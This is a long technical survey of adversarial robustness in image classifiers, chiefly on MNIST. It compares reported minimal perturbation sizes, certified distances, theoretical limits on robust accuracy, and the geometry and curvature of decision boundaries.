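They then ran four attacks with perturbations limited to t/1.461. None succeeded on MNIST images closer to the decision boundary than the estimated σ. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded on one such image per dataset, so the estimated σ was too large for both. The reference distances also came from a penalty attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's. If that attack overestimated d, the ratios t/d are too low and the estimated σ is too high. The theorem is proven, but its lower bound isn't a certificate when σ is estimated.

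### Networks whose output is a distance

A designer can build a network whose margin has an L of at most 1, rather than measuring L after training. The margin is then a certified ℓ2 distance, available from a single forward pass. Hein and Andriushchenko cite an earlier method, Parseval networks, that keeps the global Lipschitz constant below 1. If the bound of 1 applies to a ten-logit network as a whole rather than to the margin, the difference between two logits can change by up to √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so the certified distance is the margin divided by √2.

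Limiting L isn't enough to make the certificate close to the true distance. Dividing the two-pixel network's output by √26 reduces L to 1 and the margin at (0.5, 0.5) to 0.137, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.137. In the region around the image, the gradient's length is now 0.28, so the margin falls far more slowly than L allows.

The margin m equals the distance if the gradient's length never exceeds 1 and is exactly 1 along the path of steepest descent from the image to the boundary. That path then has length m, so the distance can't be more than m, and it can't be less because L = 1. To approximate this, a network needs layers that preserve the gradient's length. Weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their input preserve it. ReLU doesn't, because an inactive unit removes its part of the gradient, but an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs does, because it only reorders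 the gradient's entries.

An L of 1 doesn't by itself rule out useful certificates on MNIST. Risse and colleagues found that images of different digits were at least 3.03 apart in ℓ2. A margin function can therefore be 1.5 at every image of one digit and −1.5 at every image of another without changing by more than 1 per unit of distance. This would certify a distance of 1.5 for each image, slightly more than the median of 1.41 at which Pintor and colleagues' attack fooled an ordinary network.

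## How large are the smallest perturbations on MNIST?

Searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation on ordinarily trained MNIST networks have mostly found an average root-mean-square change between 0.036 and 0.067 of the pixel range. For ℓ∞, the largest change to any pixel has averaged between 0.038 and 0.134. Only the ℓ1 averages are below 0.01, when expressed as the mean absolute change per pixel. All these perturbations are much smaller than the difference between two digits, since any two MNIST training images with different labels differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel.

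### The reported sizes on one scale

This table leaves out networks trained to resist attacks. The "fraction" column gives the root-mean-square change for ℓ2, the mean absolute change for ℓ1 and the largest change for ℓ∞.

| Year | Source | Network | Norm and method | Reported figure | Fraction of pixel range | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues | Two layers of 100 sigmoid units | ℓ2, L-BFGS penalty | Mean 0.058 | 0.058 | Upper bound |
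| 2015 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | LeNet | ℓ2, DeepFool | 0.20 of the image's norm | about 0.067 | Upper bound, pixel limits ignored |
| 2015 | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Fully connected | ℓ2, DeepFool | 0.11 of the image's norm | about 0.037 | Upper bound, pixel limits ignored |
| 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | Convolutional | ℓ2, their own attack | Mean 1.36 | 0.049 | Upper bound |
| 2016 | Carlini and Wagner | Convolutional | ℓ∞, their own attack | Mean 0.13 | 0.13 | Upper bound |
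| 2016 | Bastani and colleagues | LeNet | ℓ∞, linear program | Mean 12.4 grey levels, nearest 7.15% of images only | 0.049 | Upper bound |
| 2017 | Carlini and colleagues | Three layers of 24 units | ℓ∞, Reluplex, targeted | Mean 0.038, 38 of 90 runs | 0.038 | Exact |
| 2017 | Carlini and colleagues | Three layers of 24 units | ℓ1, Reluplex, targeted | Mean 7.49, all 90 runs | 0.0096 | 6 exact, 84 upper bounds |
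| 2017 | Tjeng and colleagues | First of two small networks | ℓ1, mixed-integer program, targeted | Mean 7.36 | 0.0094 | Exact |
| 2020 | Croce and Hein | Ordinary | ℓ2, FAB | Mean 1.00 | 0.036 | Upper bound |
| 2020 | Croce and Hein | Ordinary | ℓ∞, FAB | Mean 0.066 | 0.066 | Upper bound |
| 2021 | Pintor and colleagues | Ordinary | ℓ2, FMN | Median 1.41 | 0.050 | Upper bound |
| 2021 | Pintor and colleagues | Ordinary | ℓ∞, FMN | Median 0.134 | 0.134 | Upper bound |
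| 2021 | Pintor and colleagues | Ordinary | ℓ1, FMN | Median 5.57 | 0.0071 | Upper bound |
| 2021 | Tsay and colleagues | Two layers of 50 units | ℓ1, mixed-integer program, runner-up class | Mean 6.51, solved cases | 0.0083 | Exact |
| 2023 | Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | Ordinary | ℓ2, SuperDeepFool | Median 1.34 | 0.048 | Upper bound |
| 2026 | Le and Cao | Ten small networks | ℓ∞, verifier | 54.3% of images safe at 0.007 | 0.007, or 0.002 if they measured after normalising | Certified |

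Later work has confirmed the mean ℓ2 size of 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016. Rony and colleagues measured 1.40 with the same attack in 2018, and the medians from 2021 and 2023 are also close.

The ℓ∞ figures vary more, probably in large part because the networks differ. FAB's perturbations had a mean ℓ∞ size of 0.066 on Croce and Hein's ordinary network, but a median of 0.138 on the network Pintor and colleagues attacked. The two groups also used different numbers of restarts, but this and the difference between mean and median are unlikely to double the result.

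The choice of norm matters even more, as the three medians from Pintor and colleagues' network show. The ℓ1 attack concentrates its changes in a few pixels, and dividing the total change by 784 averages them with the unchanged pixels. An ℓ1 size of 5.57 requires changing at least six pixels, since none can change by more than 1.

### The six networks of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues perturbed the training images of six MNIST networks until each network misclassified all of its images, and reported the average root-mean-square change:

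| Network | Training error | Test error | Root-mean-square change | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two layers of 100 sigmoid units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two layers of 200 sigmoid units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units, plus a classifier | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

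The three linear classifiers differ only in weight decay, a penalty on squared weights during training. Raising it from 0.0001 to 1 more than doubled the distance to the boundary but nearly tripled the test error. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't move the boundary, so the distance can't have grown only because the weights shrank. Weight decay must also have changed their relative sizes. With little decay, training can put large weights on combinations of pixels that vary only slightly between digits, and a small change to such a combination can then cross the boundary. Heavy decay keeps those weights small, so the classifier relies on coarser differences and makes more mistakes.

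This trade-off doesn't hold across different kinds of network. The network with two layers of 100 units had almost the same distance as the first linear classifier but less than a quarter of its test error. The autoencoder, a network first trained to reconstruct its input, had a distance about 50% longer than the 100-unit network's and made only slightly more errors.

The 2013 distances are probably somewhat too long. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the L-BFGS penalty method and DeepFool on the same networks in 2015, the L-BFGS perturbations were 9% longer on the fully connected network and 25% longer on LeNet. Szegedy and colleagues also defined their search as targeting a chosen wrong class, and they didn't report how they chose that class on MNIST. In Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 results, the average wrong class was 29% farther away than the closest one.

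In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set in half, trained three networks on the halves and perturbed the test images. The average distances were 0.062, 0.059 and 0.058, so test images were about as far from the boundary as training images.

They also tested each network on images perturbed to fool another. The perturbations for the first network caused 26.2% errors on a different architecture trained on the same half of the training data, and 5.9% on the same architecture trained on the other half. Both networks misclassified about 2% of unmodified test images. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. A minimal perturbation for one network is therefore usually too small to fool another, but it often works when scaled up.

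### How the distance changes during training

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses DeepFool to estimate the distance to the decision boundary after every epoch (one pass through the training data) for 1,000 randomly chosen training and test images. The main results are for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later.

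On MNIST, they used a fully connected network and saw a "small but visible" fall after the first epoch, although the test error had little room left to improve. They plot this but don't give numbers. As in the 2013 experiments, training and test images had similar distances.

Mickisch and colleagues have not proven why the distances shrank. The distances were already shrinking while the test error was still falling, which is evidence against overfitting. Adversarial training kept them higher with the same architecture, which is evidence against the idea that the network is too small to be both accurate and robust.

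They also compared correctly and wrongly classified images. For a wrongly classified image, they measured the change needed to alter the network's answer, whereas a robustness–perturbation curve assigns such an image a distance of zero. On Fashion-MNIST, the wrongly classified images were much closer to the boundary on average. The paper's appendix presents a plot as the MNIST result, but the caption says Fashion-MNIST, so the finding is less certain for MNIST.

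Mickisch and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because the training loss penalises mistakes, which pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. Once the boundary has passed an image, the network classifies it correctly, but the image is still close to the boundary and lowers the average distance for the correctly classified group. In support of this explanation, most images that the network misclassified in one epoch were ones it had also misclassified in the previous epoch.

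All these distances come from DeepFool. If DeepFool overshoots by different amounts at different stages of training, the average measured distance can change even when the true distance doesn't. When DeepFool failed on an image, the researchers added random noise and tried again, which could have lengthened some perturbations further. They recommend checking the results with stronger attacks or formal verification.

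### Is a change under 0.01 enough?

The answer depends on which per-pixel measure the 0.01 refers to. One successful attack confirms the claim for an image, but only an exact search or a certificate can refute it.

The ℓ1 rows of the table show that, for several networks, a mean absolute change of 0.01 per pixel is enough on average to change the classification. Carlini and colleagues' average includes 84 upper bounds, but replacing them with exact distances could only lower the average.

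Tsay and colleagues report even smaller exact ℓ1 distances. For networks with two layers of 50, 75 or 100 units each, the mean distances were 6.51, 4.41 and 2.73, or 0.0083, 0.0056 and 0.0035 per pixel. But each mean covers only the images that all three of their encodings solved within an hour, which is at most 52, 16 and 7 images. As with Carlini and colleagues' finished runs, these were probably the images closest to the boundary, so the falling means don't show that larger networks are more fragile.

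Spreading an attack's total change evenly over the image would usually undo the attack, even when the mean absolute change is small. Tsay and colleagues note that an ℓ1 size of 5, if distributed evenly, is an ℓ∞ change of about 0.006. In the earlier linear example, 100 pixels have weight differences of 0.14 and the rest have none, so the ℓ1 distance is 1.5/0.14 = 10.7. Spreading that total over all 784 pixels puts most of it on pixels with no effect and removes only about an eighth of the margin.

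The lowest average root-mean-square change in the table is 0.036. For the true average to be below 0.01, the true distances would have to be, on average, less than a third of what the attack found. Exact searches haven't shown errors that large, even on the difficult 9 where Carlini and colleagues found gaps of up to 47% in ℓ∞, so an average below 0.01 is unlikely in ℓ2, though still possible.

Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the claim is false on the 38 runs that finished, where the exact mean is 0.038. These distances are targeted, and the nearest wrong class would be closer. But scaling 0.038 by the ratio between the closest and the average class in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ results still gives about 0.031, three times the claimed size.

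A figure below 0.01 can also come from mistaking a result for AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, for an MNIST result. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 photographs altered so that AlexNet classified them all as ostriches. AlexNet's input contains about 150,000 numbers, compared with 784 for MNIST, so a root-mean-square change of 0.0065 corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of about 2.5. That is larger than the 1.6 for their 100-unit MNIST network, but it is spread over far more pixels.

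The same paper contains another trap. To enlarge a perturbation to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, it prints the formula

x + 0.1·(x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂,

where x′ is the adversarial image. Taken literally, this produces an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, which is a root-mean-square change of only 0.0036. The surrounding text makes clear that the researchers meant 0.1 per pixel.

Squaring has a similar effect, turning a root-mean-square change of 0.058 into a mean squared change of 0.0034, which looks well below 0.01. The 0.0036 that Brendel and colleagues reported for their Boundary Attack is also a mean squared change. Reporting the multiplier of a raw gradient can also produce a number below 0.01.

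### Test images within 0.01 of the boundary

Some images can lie within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 of the decision boundary even if the average distance is much larger. In the linear example with 784 equal weight differences of 0.05, changing each pixel by 0.01 can reduce the logit margin by 0.39. If only two classes matter, a margin of 0.39 corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the correct digit. A change this small can therefore change the prediction only for images that the linear classifier is already unsure about. Images that a network already misclassifies also count as within this distance because they need no perturbation.

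The studies in the table don't report the share of test images that have an adversarial perturbation of 0.01 or less in ℓ∞, but Bastani and colleagues' results for LeNet give an upper bound on the share their algorithm found. It found adversarial images within 20 grey levels (0.078) for 7.15% of the test set, at an average distance of 12.4 levels. If a share q of these were within 0.01 (2.55 levels), the average would be at most 2.55q + 20(1 − q), since none was farther than 20 levels. For the average to be 12.4, q can be at most 44%, so the algorithm found perturbations of 0.01 or less for at most 3.1% of the test images.

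The true share could be higher because, to save time, the algorithm searched only the region around each image where the network is linear and targeted only the second most likely class. The result also depends heavily on the attack. The fast gradient sign method with a step of 20 grey levels fooled the same network on only one of the 10,000 test images.

Tjeng and colleagues' exact verification gives a firmer limit for a convolutional network trained for certified robustness. Its worst-case error under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1 was 4.38%, so its error at 0.01 can't be higher.

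Some individual images have exact minimum perturbations far below 0.01 when measured by mean absolute change per pixel. The smallest ℓ1 distances on Tjeng and colleagues' two small networks were 0.40 and 1.13, or 0.0005 and 0.0014 per pixel. These distances don't establish whether any ℓ∞ minimum is far below 0.01, because an ℓ1 distance of 0.40 is compatible with any ℓ∞ distance between 0.0005 and 0.40. The images that Le and Cao's verifier left uncertified at 0.008 don't establish this either.

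### Half the distance between two digits

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest two images with different labels in the full MNIST training set are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.812. Risse and colleagues' earlier minimum of 0.88 came from 10,000 images. A classifier can be both correct and robust on every image only up to half the minimum distance, so using the full training set lowers this limit from 0.44 to about 0.37.

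The limit is half the separation because the image midway between two digits can have only one label. Moving the boundary away from one digit brings it closer to the other.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can reach this limit. Their classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest member of each class and chooses the closest class. If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the correct class is still the closest. For the MNIST training images, the classifier therefore chooses the correct class under every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.368.

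The median ℓ∞ distance of 0.134 on Pintor and colleagues' ordinary network is a little over a third of that limit, and Carlini and colleagues' exact mean of 0.038 is about a tenth. In ℓ2, the median of 1.41 is much closer to the limit of 1.52, but that limit comes from the two most similar digits in Risse and colleagues' sample, and most digits have a higher limit.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on standard image datasets, and attribute the conflict seen in practice to current training methods. Their measurements support the existence of a robust classifier, but learning one from examples is harder. Their proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that can occur in each class. A new handwritten digit isn't in the training set, so its distance to the nearest training image of the same digit isn't zero. If that distance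 is a, and the nearest training image of another digit is at distance b, a nearest-neighbour classifier guarantees robustness only up to (b − a)/2. For example, if a = 0.75 and b = 0.81, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 0.03.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist but be hard to learn. It constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In every distribution, the sign of one feature gives the label, so a learning algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. The other features also determine the label, but through one of so many possible functions that the relation is hard to learn from examples. The construction shows that separation between classes isn't enough to make robustness learnable, but it is artificial and doesn't show that MNIST is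 this difficult.

### Limits that hold for every classifier

Half the separation limits the worst-off image. A bound on the average error has to account for which images conflict with one another. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, treat this as an optimisation over all possible classifiers.

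Let ψ(x) be the lowest probability that a classifier gives the correct class of image x under any perturbation up to ε. If images of several digits can all reach the same perturbed image, the classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among those digits there. The best possible average is therefore the solution of

maximise the average of ψ(x), subject to Σ ψ(xᵢ) ≤ 1 for every set of images xᵢ from different classes that can reach a common point, and ψ(x) ≥ 0.

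One minus this average is a lower bound on the error of every classifier. Earlier work derived this bound for classification error, and the 2025 paper extends it to other losses, including cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the problem is to maximise the average of log ψ(x) under the same constraints.

An example with three images shows the difference. Suppose a 4 can reach a common point with each of two 9s. To minimise the error, a classifier misclassifies the 4 and gets both 9s right, so the lowest possible error is one third. Under cross-entropy, giving the 4 a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. The best choice is a probability of one third for the 4 and two thirds for each 9, which gives an average loss of 0.64. Since −log p is at least 1 − p, the error bound implies a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.33, but the direct calculation gives nearly twice that.

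In the MNIST training set, no two images of different digits can reach a common point under ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 0.368, so the bound on error is zero at those sizes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier calculations on standard datasets that also found a bound of zero at typical perturbation sizes. Ordinary networks' average distances are 0.04 to 0.13, well below 0.368, so overlap between the digits can't cause their fragility.

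Changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier can then do no better than guess the most common digit, which makes up about 11% of MNIST, so its error is at least 89%. Between 0.368 and 0.5, this lower bound on error rises as more images of different digits can be changed into the same image.

Checking every combination of ten classes takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that checking only smaller combinations still gives a valid lower bound, though it may be weaker. With pairs alone, the uniform grey image would allow ψ = 1/2 for every digit, and the bound at 0.5 would fall from 89% to 50%.

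## How far away is the boundary in other directions?

If the boundary is flat, the distance to it in a random direction is typically 28 times the shortest distance, which on MNIST is usually farther than the pixel limits allow. Random noise therefore rarely fools a network, even when the boundary is only 1.4 away in ℓ2. A deliberate search works much better than random noise, and on one ordinary network, for about half of the digits, it found three mutually perpendicular directions that reached the boundary within a distance of 2.

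### The factor of 28

Suppose an image is at ℓ2 distance d from a flat boundary, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary. Moving the image a distance r along another unit vector u brings it r(u·n) closer, so it crosses the boundary at r = d/(u·n). This distance is shortest when u = n, where it equals d. For a random u, the squared components along 784 perpendicular axes add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the squared component along n is 1/784 on average. The typical size of u·n is therefore 1/28, which gives a typical crossing distance of 28d.

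The distance in individual directions varies widely around this value. Half of the directions point away from the boundary and never cross it, and half of the rest cross it beyond 42d.

On the ordinary network that Pintor and colleagues attacked, the median d was 1.41, so 28d is about 39. That is longer than any possible change to an MNIST image, since turning every pixel from black to white is a change of length 28. Most random directions leave the pixel range immediately, because they darken some pixels that are already black.

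The same calculation applies to noise. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel moves the image by about 7, five times the minimum distance to the boundary. But the movement along n has a standard deviation of only 0.25, and the image must move 1.41 in that direction to cross the boundary. If pixel values are not limited to a fixed range, the chance of crossing is about one in a hundred million.

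In ℓ∞, the factor depends on the margin's gradient v. Changing every pixel by t with random signs typically changes the margin by t·‖v‖₂, while the best choice of signs changes it by t·‖v‖₁. The ratio is 28 in the earlier linear example, where all 784 weight differences are equal, but only 10 when 100 pixels share all the weight equally.

A search that can combine m random perpendicular directions finds a closer boundary point, typically at a distance of √(784/m)·d, which is 4d for 49 directions and 2d for 196. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard studied the nearest misclassified point in such random subspaces in 2016, according to *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026).

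### How a slight curve changes the answer

A direction parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it. If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius 100 around the correct class, with the image inside and 1.41 from the surface, the same direction reaches the boundary after a distance of 16.7. If the sphere encloses the wrong class and the image is outside it at the same distance from the surface, only one or two random directions in a million reach the boundary.

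Both spheres are nearly flat at the scale of a minimal perturbation, bending by only 0.01 over a sideways distance of 1.41. A boundary with radius of curvature R bends by 392d²/R over a sideways distance of 28d, so the factor of 28 is reliable only if R is much larger than 392d. The shortest distance alone therefore can't predict the distance in a random direction.

### Towards noise and towards other digits

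Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the decision boundary along three lines from each MNIST test image. The first line followed the loss gradient, as in an ℓ2 version of the fast gradient sign method. The second led to the nearest test image of a different digit, and the third to a uniform random noise image that the classifier put in a different class. They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 until the label changed.

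For a fully connected network, the mean distance along the gradient was 1.64. For logistic regression, the boundary was about 4 away in the direction of another digit. Boundaries were farthest away in the direction of noise, but that distance can't have averaged more than about 16, because a typical digit is only that far from a noise image and the boundary lies between them.

A distance of 16 is well below 28 × 1.64 = 46, but the lines towards noise aren't random directions in the sense used in the calculation above. They brighten almost the whole background at once, and Tramèr and colleagues kept only noise images with a different label.

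They also compared the boundaries of different classifiers along the same line. In the gradient direction, the boundaries of two ordinary fully connected networks were 0.32 apart on average, much less than the distance of 1.64 from the image to the boundary. This fits the 2013 results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose minimal perturbations seldom fooled a second network until the researchers enlarged them.

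Moving images in a direction chosen without looking at the network can also cause many misclassifications. Tramèr and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, then moved each image a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. A person could still easily recognize the correct digits.

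The boundary is close along the difference between two class averages, as expected, because that difference is useful to a classifier. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) connects the distance to a network's boundary with the features in its training data, and argues that deep networks tend to become invariant to features that don't help separate the classes. The boundary is then far away along those features.

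When a perturbation is restricted to a subspace, the ℓ2 distance to a linear classifier's boundary is the margin divided by the length of v's projection onto that subspace. In the example where 100 pixels have all the weight, the distance is 1.07 if only those pixels can change and infinite if only the other 684 can.

The subspace can also consist of spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are gradual changes across the image and high frequencies are fine detail. Modas cites evidence that image classifiers in general are more sensitive to small perturbations at low frequencies than at high ones. The reverse could be true on MNIST, where the digits' strokes have sharp edges.

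### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many perpendicular directions reach the boundary within a given length ε. If the boundary is flat, each one needs a component of at least d/ε along n. The squares of these components can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most (ε/d)² such directions. They proved that this number, rounded down and capped at 784, is achievable by tilting all the directions equally towards n. At ε = 28d, all 784 fit. (The paper prints the ratio upside down where it applies this result to the loss.)

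With ε = 5, a fully connected MNIST network had an average of 44 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a deeper network. A convolutional network had an average of 15, about 2 of which also fooled another convolutional network.

For an image at a distance of 1.64, the flat-boundary formula allows only nine directions. Part of the gap may arise because the 1.64 comes from a different network and because averaging (ε/d)² heavily weights images close to the boundary. Curvature in the boundary could also add directions.

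Clipping is another likely cause. Tramèr and colleagues clipped the perturbed images to the pixel range before classifying them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

The count of 44 may be too high because clipping can make perpendicular perturbations overlap. When two perturbations are perpendicular, their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero, with the positive products canceling the negative ones. Clipping prevents black pixels from darkening, so on those pixels both perturbations are zero or positive and no product is negative. If every pixel starts at black or white, clipping two random perpendicular perturbations typically reduces the angle between them from 90 to about 71 degrees. The limit of (ε/d)² doesn't apply to directions that overlap like this, since any number of them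 can share the same useful component.

*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) has the same problem. He, Li and Song searched along 784 random perpendicular directions and their opposites, which would cover the space of MNIST images evenly if they had not clipped the results.

Their comparison is still informative about clipped noise. On MNIST, adversarial training increased the average root-mean-square size of the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations from 0.073 to 0.088, but it brought the boundary closer in the random directions. On CIFAR-10, it also moved the boundary farther away in the random directions. Improving robustness to worst-case changes therefore doesn't always improve robustness to random ones.

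### Searching for one closest direction after another

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by making the pixel limits part of the search. They first look for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. Each search solves

minimise 1/L(x + δ) + κ·‖δ‖₂, subject to a wrong class having the highest logit, 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i, and δ·δⱼ = 0 for every earlier perturbation δⱼ.

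Here L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class, and κ is a weight set by binary search. Each length is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary in the directions still allowed.

On a flat boundary without pixel limits, this search would succeed only once, because the first perturbation would point straight at the boundary and every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary. Further successes must come from curvature, from the boundary with another class, or from pixel limits that tilt the first perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues' construction divides the most useful direction equally among all the perturbations, so the two methods' counts aren't comparable.

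For MNIST, Paiton and colleagues used 500 test images, 50 of each digit. The table gives accuracy after moving by an ℓ2 size of 2 or 4 along individual directions:

| Direction | Ordinary network, size 2 | Ordinary network, size 4 | Adversarially trained, size 2 | Adversarially trained, size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77% | 0.0% | 68.99% | 0.59% |
| 2 | 18.34% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 9.46% |
| 3 | 47.91% | 0.2% | 95.01% | 27.99% |
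| 4 | 71.58% | 4.14% | 96.59% | 46.52% |
| 5 | 83.54% | 15.05% | 97.57% | 65.77% |
| 10 | 93.55% | 32.74% | 98.56% | 80.16% |

All 500 images were initially classified correctly, so the percentages appear to be the share that survived multiplied by the network's test accuracy. If so, 1.77% corresponds to nine images. The median distance along the third direction is just under 2 on the ordinary network, or 0.07 as a root-mean-square change. On the adversarially trained network, the median reaches about 4 at the fourth direction.

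The later rows probably leave out images for which the search had already failed. From the fifth direction on, the ordinary network's percentages no longer correspond to whole numbers of images out of 500. At size 4, its accuracy falls from 37.46% along the ninth direction to 32.74% along the tenth, although the boundary should be at least as far away in each direction as in the one before.

The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images. On CIFAR-10, it found 50 directions for each of the 100 images tested and stopped there. The distance to the boundary also grew much more slowly from one direction to the next on CIFAR-10. For perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 0.25, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.91% along the first direction and only 10.48% along the tenth.

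Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty on MNIST to pixels that start at or near their limits. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular makes this worse. If two perturbations brighten the same black pixels, the products of their changes there are positive, and only opposite changes to pixels with ink can cancel them. Each new perturbation must therefore change mostly different background pixels or offset the overlap within the digit.

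### Between the directions

The boundary could be close along several directions but still far away between them. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace and used a binary search to find the boundary along each mixture. On CIFAR-10, the distances grew smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. Less often, the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them.

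The MNIST results are harder to interpret because, with six directions on the ordinary network, the boundary was outside the pixel range for 90% of the mixtures. A mixture with a negative weight subtracts a perturbation, and subtracting one that brightened black pixels tends to push them below 0. Only one random mixture in 64 has no negative weights. Paiton and colleagues report distances only for boundary points inside the range, so their MNIST distances describe a small, unrepresentative share of the subspace. Most of the adversarial images they found lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the pixel limits.

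### Measuring the curvature

At any point on a smooth boundary, the curvature in a direction t along the boundary is

−(t·Ht) / ‖v‖₂,

where v is the gradient of the logit margin, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and t has length 1. A positive value means that the boundary bends towards the image. At the closest boundary point, the radius of curvature, which is one divided by the curvature, can't then be smaller than the distance, because the boundary would otherwise come closer to the image somewhere else.

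In the earlier two-pixel example with margin x₁x₂ − 0.1 and image (0.8, 0.4), the closest boundary point is about (0.753, 0.133). The gradient there has length 0.765 and t·Ht is −0.342, so the curvature is 0.342/0.765 ≈ 0.45. The radius of curvature is therefore about 2.2, roughly eight times the image's distance of 0.271 from the boundary.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the boundary has 783 principal curvatures. These are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions that includes the most and least curved ones. Paiton and colleagues compute them from the formula for a surface on which a function is constant. They trained networks with ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, because a ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces.

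In the main experiments, on CIFAR-10, every boundary point examined had both positive and negative curvatures. Near unmodified images, the boundaries of ordinary networks bent away from the image on average. Adversarial training made boundaries flatter, and curvature was larger in the subspaces found by the search than in random ones. On MNIST, the curvatures were smaller overall.

Paiton and colleagues tested their method on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius, and report that two earlier formulas gave wrong answers. Their criticism of the first, published by Poole and colleagues in 2016, seems too strong. The average error that Paiton and colleagues report for it is always one divided by the product of dimension and radius, which is exactly what a single extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce. The formula returns this extra zero because it includes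 the direction perpendicular to the surface. The second formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, is wrong as printed because it doesn't divide the gradient by its length. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may still have computed their own curvatures correctly.

### Are adversarial examples isolated pockets?

Paiton and colleagues present their results as evidence against a hypothesis they attribute to Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, that adversarial examples are isolated. The failure of random noise to find adversarial examples is not evidence that they are isolated. Even if the boundary were flat and every image beyond it were misclassified, noise five times as long as the minimum perturbation would almost never reach those images.

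Results from He and colleagues provide a better argument for pockets. They tested a defence that classifies 100 noisy copies of an image, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and takes the majority answer. On an ordinary MNIST network, it recovered the correct digit for 95% of the adversarial images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Most of the noisy copies of these images must have been classified correctly, whereas only half would be at a flat boundary.

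A slight curve in the boundary is enough to explain this. Noise of this kind has a length of about 4.8 but moves the image only about 0.17 towards or away from a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary bends away from the original digit with a radius of 30, about 15 times the length of the attack's average perturbation. It then recedes by about 0.4 over the length of the noise, so nearly all the noisy copies end up back in the correct class. This explanation also fits other evidence that ordinary networks' boundaries tend to bend away from the image.

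He and colleagues then built an attack whose adversarial images had to stay misclassified when noise was added. Its average root-mean-square change was 0.158, about twice that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the majority vote recovered the correct label for only 1% of the digits. The misclassified region at that distance is wide enough to contain most of the noisy copies.

Tramèr and colleagues' random mixtures of directions also suggest wide regions. With an ℓ2 size of 5, the mixtures fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. Clipping doesn't invalidate these rates, because the networks misclassified the clipped images. But at least half the directions in any subspace lead away from a flat boundary, so a rate of 99% means either that the sampling favoured mixtures with positive weights or that the opposite directions reached other classes.

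These results show that isolated pockets are a poor description of adversarial examples on MNIST. Paiton and colleagues also make the broader claim that the boundary stays close throughout a large subspace, but the evidence for this is much stronger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On MNIST, the ordinary network still classified most images correctly at a distance of 2 along the fourth direction, and most mixtures left the pixel range before reaching the boundary.

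### How much boundary lies near the digits

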